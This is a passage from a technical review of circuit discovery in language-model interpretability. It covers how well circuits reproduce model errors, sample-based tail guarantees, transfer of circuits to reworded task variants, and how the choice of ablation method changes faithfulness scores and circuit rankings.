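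Searches that minimise KL divergence mostly did no better, although they try to match the model even where it is wrong. Circuits from edge pruning and ACDC reproduced 11.4% and 11.8% of the model's errors. EAP-IG reached 41.7%, but its circuit had 6,498 edges, a fifth of the graph.

A circuit may reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers because the errors are near-ties, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. The gap remained for indirect object identification but shrank on several sets of multiple-choice science questions. On one of these sets, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct choices, but only 46.7% of the correct choices with matched margins and 54.9% of the errors. The circuit was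 therefore weak on close choices in general on that set, whether the model was right or wrong.

The rarity of errors in the discovery set does not fully explain why circuits reproduce a model's errors less often than its correct answers. In a test with Google's Gemma-2 model, 38.4% of the discovery examples were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half of the weight in an ACDC search for the indirect object circuit raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

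Restoring some of the excluded attention heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues added 63 head-position pairs to the hand-made circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors.

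They then traced how the added heads produced the 137 newly recovered errors. When they replaced the information these heads read from the object word with information from the word "snack", the model chose the right name in 107 cases. The object therefore influences the choice of name through heads that the hand-made circuit leaves out. This supports part of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion, but it does not show which property of the object matters, and it concerns prompts where the full model is wrong.

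### What a sample can guarantee about the tail

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's percentile guarantee uses order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size. Suppose we want an upper bound on the true 99th percentile, the divergence that 99% of prompts do not exceed.

1. Draw n = 1,049 prompts independently, each with a corrupted prompt, and compute the divergence on each.
2. Choose a safety margin ε, here 0.005, and sort the divergences from smallest to largest.
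3. Take the value at position k = (0.99 + 0.005) · 1,049, rounded up, which is position 1,044. This is the sixth-largest divergence, and it serves as the bound.
4. Work out how the bound could fail. It is too low only if at least 1,044 of the draws came from below the true 99th percentile, which leaves at most five from the top 1%.

Each draw falls below the true percentile with probability p = 0.99, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the bound holds is

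Pr(fewer than k draws fall below) = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 draws come from the top 1%. The probability of getting five or fewer is just under 5%, so the bound holds with 95% confidence. The exact calculation is worth the small effort because a looser formula based on Hoeffding's inequality would require 59,915 draws for the same guarantee.

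The draws must be independent, but the million mixed pairs were not, because each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 draws, which lowers the confidence for the 99th percentile to 93%.

The same reasoning covers a test with no failures. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, for example a divergence above 1 nat. If the true failure rate is f, then n independent prompts produce no failures with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

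n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a circuit passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln(1 − f) is close to −f for small f. The bound is 6% after 50 prompts, 0.3% after 1,000, and 0.008% after 36,084. Showing that fewer than one prompt in a million fails would take about three million tests with no failure.

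Both guarantees hold only if the test prompts played no part in choosing the circuit. They also apply only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't cover a reworded task. Neither limits the size of the rarest errors, such as those in the earlier trigger example. The largest divergence in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the indirect object circuit may diverge by more than 8.83 nats on other prompts.

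### Comparing a circuit with chance

A divergence of 0.59 nats has no obvious meaning by itself. Shi and colleagues tried to provide a reference point with five hypothesis tests, including the equivalence test mentioned earlier. They studied two synthetic circuits and four discovered ones. The synthetic circuits come from transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. The discovered circuits are for the indirect object, greater-than, docstring and induction tasks. In induction, a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after reading "Dursley".

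| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model about as often as the full model outscores it | None |
| Independence | Leave behind, when removed, a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one | Induction; conflicting results for docstring |
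| Sufficiency | Match the full model better than at least 90% of random circuits | All four, against random circuits of varying sizes |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit of the same size | All four, if the random circuit comes from the excluded edges |

Both synthetic circuits passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit passed minimality, but they write in the appendix that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges were significant. The indirect object and greater-than circuits failed minimality, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% and about half of their edges, respectively, with little loss of faithfulness.

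The equivalence test comes closest to checking whether a circuit matches the model, but it counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. The circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 against a model with 3 and 3 would pass, because it outscores the model on half of the prompts and the test tolerates 40% to 60%. The indirect object circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, docstring on 10%, greater-than on 7% and induction on 3%, all well below that range.

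Passing the equivalence, independence or minimality test also means only that the data did not contradict the ideal. With few prompts, a poor circuit can pass because there is too little evidence to reject it. If a circuit outscored the model on 2 prompts out of 10, the equivalence test would not reject it at the 5% level (p = 0.18), but it would if the circuit outscored the model on 20 out of 100. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

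A circuit passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if the evidence favours it, so a pass carries more weight, but these tests compare it with random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits up to 90% of the model's size, while the docstring and induction circuits did so against random circuits 30% of its size. This shows that the researchers had picked out edges that matter for the task, but not that the remaining gap between circuit and model is small. The indirect object circuit passed both tests even though it confidently names the wrong person on some matched pairs.

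## Do circuits still match the model when the task is worded differently?

Many circuits stop matching the full model when the wording changes, even when the model still does the task well. The prompts in the previous section came from the same generators as the discovery sets, so they all followed familiar templates. An off-distribution test runs the unchanged circuit on prompts that pose the same task in another form. The largest such test compared 136 pairs of task variants, and the circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of them.

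### An extra sentence in the indirect object task

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats the right name, but they did not run their circuit on those prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on two such variants. One inserts "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so both names occur twice. The other also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. The circuit supposedly works by ruling out the repeated name, so it should favor neither name in the first variant and "John" in the second.

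They ran the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two logit differences, without a baseline.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than its supposed algorithm would, and better than the full model. Based on the average logit differences, the full model's probability for "Mary" over "John" falls from 0.97 on the original prompts to 0.77 when "Mary" occurs three times. The circuit's probability is 0.96 in both cases.

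The reason is the ablation. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the heads that detect repeated names matter only at the second "John". Wang and colleagues kept these heads at that position and replaced their output elsewhere with averages. In the new prompts "Mary" is also repeated. The full model detects this, and one head that reads the repetition signals splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit lacks the signal from "Mary", so this head attends mainly to "John", and the circuit rules out "John" almost every time. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. As with the dropped path in the earlier trigger example, the missing signal had little effect on the discovery prompts but matters on the new ones.

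Nainani and colleagues still conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Most of its heads attend to the same tokens as before, and attention scores typically change by less than 0.05. The new circuits they found on the altered prompts contained every component of the original circuit, with an edge overlap of 92% for the first variant and 85% for the second. The additions were edges from the extra tokens. This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small reuses the same components, but the original circuit does not match the model on these prompts.

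### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested transfer more broadly, on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B (from Alibaba) and Llama-3.1-8B, using the instruction-tuned versions of the last two. They used four tasks:

- Indirect object identification.
- Entity binding: the prompt places objects in boxes, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then asks what one of the boxes contains.
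- Addition, such as "10 + 50 =".
- Sequence completion: the model continues a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt.

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words. In one indirect object variant, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. Eight of the entity-binding variants list eight objects each and differ only in which list position the question is about. They compared only variants that differed in a single respect, and they left out tasks that a model does poorly.

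1. For each variant, find a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's edges.
2. Run the circuit from variant A on 200 held-out prompts from variant B, and compute its faithfulness score.
3. Subtract this from the score that B's own circuit gets on the same prompts. The result is the shortfall.
4. Estimate how much a score varies by chance. Draw two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 held-out prompts, score that variant's own circuit on both, and record the difference. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor.
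5. Count the transfer from A to B as a failure if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors.

The median noise floor was 0.056. For one pair it was about 1.22, because the full model and the fully ablated model had almost the same logit difference on one variant, which made the score's denominator close to zero. Rai and colleagues excluded that pair, leaving 136 pairs.

In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which object the question asks about can cause a large shortfall. The circuit found on questions about the first object scores 0.80 on those questions and between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about positions two to seven. On questions about the eighth object it scores 0.27, while the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, a shortfall of 0.66. Rai and colleagues describe this in their main text as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full table shows that 0.93 is the score of the eighth-position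 circuit. That circuit has no shortfall on questions about the first object, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs of task variants whose circuits transfer in neither direction as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. Three of these pairs come from replacing names with letters, which broke transfer in both directions in every model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, while the circuit found on letters scored 0.83. Another is an indirect object pair in Llama-3.1-8B, and the remaining three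 compare the eighth position in entity binding with an earlier one. Some of these failures are marginal, including one where the shortfall was 0.059 and the noise floor was 0.053.

### How much the counts can bear

The 86 one-way pairs are weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit can fail the test without getting any worse on the new prompts. For entity binding on Qwen2.5-7B, the search found a poor circuit on lists of three objects, and it scores only 0.41 there. It scores between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths, so it loses almost nothing when the prompts change. All six pairs that include this circuit still count as one-way, because the other lengths have better circuits of their own.

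Some failures are also too small to matter. All the addition circuits score at least 0.90 on every variant they were tested on, and the two one-way results come from shortfalls of about 0.03. The test detects differences this small because the noise floors for addition are so low.

The 43 two-way pairs may still include poor matches, because a circuit fails the test only if its score is too low. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-object circuit scores 1.11. The eight-object circuit's logit difference rises above the ablated baseline by about twice as much as the full model's, yet the transfer counts as a success. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a score that penalises errors in both directions. It equals 1 minus the distance between the faithfulness score and 1, or zero if that distance is more than 1. With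 this score, 1.98 would become 0.02 and 1.11 would become 0.89.

The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, although a new search on other prompts from the same variant would return a somewhat different circuit. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two. The overlap was 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap barely separates these two groups. Pairs that transferred neither way had a lower median, 0.45.

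### One circuit for two mechanisms

If a model handles two kinds of prompt differently, a circuit found using a mix of both may still score well. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from different tasks. They searched for three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, using 600 prompts and keeping 5% of the edges for each.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
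|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits perform poorly on each other's task. The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than the fully ablated model. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so its scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search therefore put together most of what each task needs.

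Researchers usually interpret a circuit by working out what each component does and then describing one algorithm for the whole. Such a description would be wrong for the mixed circuit, since many of its edges matter for only one kind of prompt. The same could happen within a single task, for example if the model treats active and passive sentences differently. A high score on varied prompts is evidence that the circuit contains the parts of the model needed for those prompts, but it does not show that the model uses the same parts for all of them.

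Mixing does not always have this effect. With EAP, the cruder method, the circuit found on the same mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Seven of the nine mixtures tested with EAP showed the main pattern.

The mix of prompts used to find a circuit also matters. Rai and colleagues combined indirect object and sequence completion prompts to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small. With 30% indirect object prompts, this circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's indirect object score, and with 40% it matched that score. A circuit may therefore include only part of the mechanism for a wording that is rare in the discovery set.

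Adding more wordings to the discovery set should make the circuit match the model more closely on those wordings, but the circuit may then include more mechanisms, which would make it harder to interpret.

### Why adding data may not be enough

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem earlier in their bracket models, and they suggest two explanations. The sample used to simplify the model may not have contained the inputs that would reveal the missing features, in which case a broader sample would help. Alternatively, a feature may be important for new inputs but weak in the model's activations, so a method that keeps only the strongest directions would drop it even if the sample included the right inputs.

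Replacing each attention vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres led to the same kind of mismatch on unfamiliar structures as compressing the vectors. Both simplifications also matched the original model less well on deeper nesting, where that model was right about 75% of the time.

At familiar depths, the original model and a version compressed to eight dimensions made similar errors, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. Beyond the training depth of ten, their errors diverged, and the compressed model was no longer a good guide to the original. It did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often still succeeded.

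For the models trained on Java code, the gap between Java and unfamiliar languages was larger when predicting closing brackets and repeated names than when predicting spaces and keywords. Predicting a closing bracket or repeated name requires the model to find one particular earlier character or word. The gap may be smaller for spaces and keywords because the nearby text is usually enough to predict them. The standard circuit tasks, such as copying the right name, are more like predicting brackets and repeated names.

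### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, a four-step method that first sorts the prompts into groups and then finds a separate circuit for each group.

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) to group prompts with similar numbers.
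4. Run the usual circuit search on each group.

The method does not use task or variant labels, but when Rai and colleagues gave it prompts from a mix of tasks, every group it formed in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small it formed seven groups, three for sequence completion and four for the indirect object task. The sequence completion circuits scored close to zero on almost all indirect object prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks.

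Separating variants of one task is harder. The rule for choosing the number of groups typically split these prompts into ten groups when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of groups to the true number of variants, which a researcher with unlabelled data would not know.

With this help, the method separated the two variants in all seven pairs where circuits transfer in neither direction. In four of these pairs, circuits from different groups also clearly worked on different variants, and the pattern was weaker in a fifth. Random groups produced a visible division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It therefore detects large differences, which a researcher might have found by comparing variants directly, but often misses smaller ones.

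Rai and colleagues also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. Without a reliable way to do this, a researcher with several circuits would not know which one to use to predict the model's answer to a prompt with unfamiliar wording. If the model answers that prompt using a mechanism it did not use on any of the original prompts, there may be no suitable circuit.

### One circuit per prompt

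The smallest possible group is a single prompt, and Wu and Barez call a circuit found for one prompt a query circuit. It is meant to explain the model's response to that prompt only, so researchers can check it by running it once. That check doesn't show whether the circuit would match the model on a reworded version of the question.

Finding a good circuit for one prompt is difficult. In GPT-2 Small, query circuits with 1,000 edges recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on their own indirect object prompt, while a single circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% on the dataset. Wu and Barez suggest that edge scores for one prompt are noisy and that averaging over many prompts removes some of the noise. The scores also measure each edge by itself, so they miss effects that depend on several edges together.

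In one case, the circuit found on an indirect object prompt failed to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, while small circuits found on paraphrases succeeded. This is another reason to be careful with transfer counts, because a circuit can fail when the search missed useful edges, even if the model handles both wordings the same way.

Wu and Barez used this observation to develop a sampling method called Best-of-N. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it found query circuits that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average with 1.3% of its edges. The standard search needed about a quarter of the edges just to beat random selection on MMLU's astronomy questions.

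### Circuits that do transfer

Some changes to the input reduce a circuit's match to the model much less. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task and format the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the training data, except in a control condition that mixed the bands.

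Running ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. In the four larger models, circuits found on rare words were also bigger.

These differences had little effect on how well the circuits worked. In the four larger models, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% to 97% of prompts with common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core that all the conditions shared. These edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, so edges that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common words.

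They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that the models used a different group of components for each rule. The same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and behaviour. The tests therefore probably did not miss a large difference between the frequency bands, though they could have missed a small one.

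These results do not contradict those of Rai and colleagues, because the experiments differ in ways that affect transfer, most obviously in the size of the change. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the pattern the model has to copy. Rai and colleagues also found that all nine sequence completion pairs transferred both ways, while changing names to letters caused failures in every model.

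Circuit size probably also affects how well a circuit transfers. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rare words kept 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. The circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but the circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger circuits containing most of the edges in the smaller ones. When they repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they no longer transferred better.

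The way researchers define the graph may matter too. Rai and colleagues tested an indirect object variant very similar to the one that caused S2 hacking, with the sentence "Mary was talking on the phone" in the middle. In GPT-2 Small, they found a circuit on ordinary prompts by ablating one edge at a time. It scored 0.95 on the variant and 0.94 on the ordinary prompts, with no sign of the overshoot that Nainani and colleagues saw. Edges in this graph apply at every token position, so a circuit that includes the heads for detecting repeated names keeps them at the second "Mary" too, while the hand-made circuit keeps them only at the second "John". That would explain the difference, but neither group tested this explanation.

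Finally, whether a circuit seems to transfer can depend on the measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues report transfer as accuracy, the share of prompts where the circuit's top word is the right one. Accuracy does not measure how confident the circuit is or whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. Their circuits had average KL divergences between 0.21 and 0.71 nats even on the frequency band used to find them. The hand-made indirect object circuit was almost always right when "Mary" occurred three times, but its logit difference on those prompts was 2.6 times the full model's.

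## Does ablation itself distort the score?

Ablation can raise or lower a circuit's score even when the circuit and the prompts stay the same. The previous section tested circuits on reworded prompts, but a circuit's internal inputs can also be off-distribution. The retained components still read from the excluded ones, so even on a familiar prompt, ablation gives them values that they might never receive in the intact model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Chuqin Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

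The effect can be large. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tried the mixed pairing, they changed only the source of the replacement activations, and the indirect object circuit's average divergence became almost nine times as large.

### One circuit, several scores

Suppose a retained component produces the whole logit difference and reads a signal s from an excluded component. In each row of the table, the full model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt.

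| Signal in the intact model | What the component computes | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s is always 1 | 3s | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| s is 1 or −1, equally often | 3s² | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| s is 1 or −1, equally often | 4 − s² | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| s is 1 or −1, and a retained signal t always equals s | 3st | 0 | 0 | 3 or −3 |

In the first row, zero ablation removes a constant that the component needs. In the second, replacing s with its average gives 0, a value that the intact model never produces, and the circuit loses its whole effect. In the third, the same average raises the circuit to 133% of the full model's logit difference. Resampling fails only in the last row, where s comes from the corrupted prompt and t from the current one, so they disagree about half the time. Resampling keeps each signal in its usual range but can break the relations between signals.

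The circuit has all the information it needs about the prompt in every row, so none of these changes comes from a missing piece of the task. In a real model, researchers can't easily separate this effect from an omission, because both appear as a gap between the circuit and the full model.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three objections that other researchers raised against mean ablation in 2022: it can push the model into unusual states in an unprincipled way, affect measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model depends on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, arguing that the loss is tolerable. In early results, even one half of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, was much harder to pass.

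### What happened to the indirect object circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier studies ablated their models and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in component size, replacement values, token positions, and whether they ablated whole nodes or single edges, among other choices.

Node ablation replaces an excluded head's output for every later component. Edge ablation replaces it only along particular connections, so one head can send its real output to one component and a replacement to another. Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as a set of edges, but they got the published score of 87% by ablating nodes, with averages over about seven sentences per template as the replacements.

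Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways:

- Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation. With edges at the specified token positions, which they consider closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered the scores.
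- Averaging over a larger reference set raised them.

A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit overshoots the model. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers would have been less confident in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

Edge ablation doesn't always give the higher score. In the word-copying task from the previous section, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits that ACDC had found by keeping only the selected edges, and also by keeping every outgoing edge of any node that was the source of a selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. The extra edges restored parts of the model that the search had removed.

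The choice of ablation can also change the baseline, which is the accuracy of the fully ablated model. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for naming an athlete's sport, with three possible answers. When they replaced every activation with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they instead used activations from a corrupted prompt, it was never right, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered with that sport. Faithfulness is measured relative to the baseline, so the same circuit accuracy gives a different score under each ablation.

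### When the ablation defines the task

Some differences between ablation methods arise because the methods test different things, so they are not distortions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. These are the same for every prompt, so resampling leaves the edge's content unchanged and a circuit can omit it. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must include the edge.

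Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested search methods that used or approximated resampling, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match resampling and adapted two of the three methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

In indirect object identification, too, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation preserves that part's contribution, which is the same on every prompt in the reference set, and so tests only how the model chooses between the names. Both are reasonable tasks, but they have different correct circuits, so a claim about "the circuit for indirect object identification" is incomplete without specifying the ablation.

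More recent figures from Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of ablation affects the scores of finished circuits. They also used optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as replacing an activation with a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. Zhang and colleagues chose constants that minimised the KL divergence from the full model. The table gives the faithfulness scores of six circuits, where 1 is a perfect match on average. The methods that found these circuits all used resampling or an approximation of it.

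| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, hand-made, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Indirect object, edge pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, hand-made, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

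Only two of the six circuits, the indirect object circuits from ACDC and edge pruning, score closer to 1 under resampling than under the other ablations. A circuit therefore does not always score best under the ablation that its discoverers used. The ranking of the circuits also changes, since the hand-made indirect object circuit is much closer to the model than the edge-pruning circuit under mean ablation but much further away under resampling.

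Small circuits may be more sensitive because ablation supplies more of their input. *Circuit Condensation* evaluates all its circuits with resampling and some with other methods as well. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B both had an accuracy of zero, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate under other ablations generally kept most of the graph. In the table, too, the score of the large EAP-IG circuit for indirect objects changes least. The scores of circuits small enough to explain therefore often depend most on the ablation method.

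### Can the worse circuit get the better score?

If ablation changed all scores by the same amount, researchers could still use them to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether the circuits' ranking stays the same. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models: indirect object, greater-than, docstring, and acronym prediction, where the model completes an acronym letter by letter. They also used ten small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark of models built to contain a known circuit.

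They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling. They also measured Q, the share of 100 separate test prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always under resampling. For greater-than, Q was instead the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer was a later year. When resampling, they ran each prompt with three different corrupted prompts and averaged the results.

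Take two circuits of equal size, B (better) and W (worse). The KL score misranks them if

Q(B) > Q(W), but KL(W) < KL(B)

The sizes must be equal because a larger circuit would usually match the model better.

KL divergence and answer agreement can conflict for harmless reasons. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 changes the answer, but its divergence from the model is only 0.0008 nats. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 keeps the answer, but its divergence is 0.49 nats. KL is arguably the better guide here, since the model gave the two names nearly equal probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near such a boundary can flip an answer, and they ask whether the resulting losses are large enough to matter.

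The first experiment used no search method. It started from each known circuit and replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside. It then compared the edited circuits with each other. The table gives the share of pairs that KL misranked on the four language-model tasks.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
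| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For greater-than under zero ablation, KL ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance, which would misrank about half of them. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better KL score had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

The resampling column is the reference because both scores there use the same kind of ablation, so they differ only in the measure and the prompts. The circuits, the prompts and Q are the same in every column, so the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% comes from the ablation. On the InterpBench models, KL misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs under resampling. In one of these models, under zero ablation, 72% of the edited circuits that Geng and colleagues compared with the known correct circuit had a better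 KL score but a lower Q. Their Q was 61 points lower on average.

The second experiment used circuits from real searches. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times each on every task. Edge-SP learns a mask over the edges, much as edge pruning does. They cut all 1,680 results to the size of the known circuit and compared circuits from the same method and task. On the four language-model tasks, KL under resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Under zero ablation, the rates ranged from 37.6% to 44.1%. Pooled over the methods, the rates under resampling were similar for logit difference (16.4%), difference in probability (17.6%) and KL (18.0%).

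The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resampling mostly reflect near-ties, which are common among circuits from the same method. The median gap in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of five points or more. For a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 runs, so the median gap amounts to two runs. Another set of 100 test prompts could easily reverse the order of two circuits that close.

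The evidence from the edited circuits under zero ablation is much stronger. Of 16,234 misranked pairs on the four tasks, 10,607 had a gap of at least five points. A researcher choosing between very different circuits could make a serious mistake with zero ablation, while mistakes with resampling are usually small.

### Giving the circuits back their normal signals

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the replaced signals caused the wrong order.

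1. They selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each pair had a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points, and KL misranked it on both the validation and the test prompts. Half of the cases came from resampling, a quarter from mean ablation and a quarter from zero ablation.
2. They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them and picked a random subset of the groups.
3. On those connections, they supplied the activations from the full model's run on the current prompt instead of the replacements. Everything else stayed the same.
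4. If KL now put the better circuit first on the validation prompts, they applied the same restoration to the test prompts. They counted the case as repaired only if the order was right there too.
5. They tried ten subsets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%.

This repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

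The result shows that a few replaced signals can determine which circuit looks better. The result is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake, because each case had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the order on both sets of prompts, at least one would succeed in 99.5% of cases. The attempts were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls to settle this. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that KL had ranked correctly. If it reversed most of those too, the 96 repairs would show only that the order is easy to reverse.

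They also selected only persistent cases, so 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general. They note that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnosis and not as a new way to score circuits.

### No neutral setting

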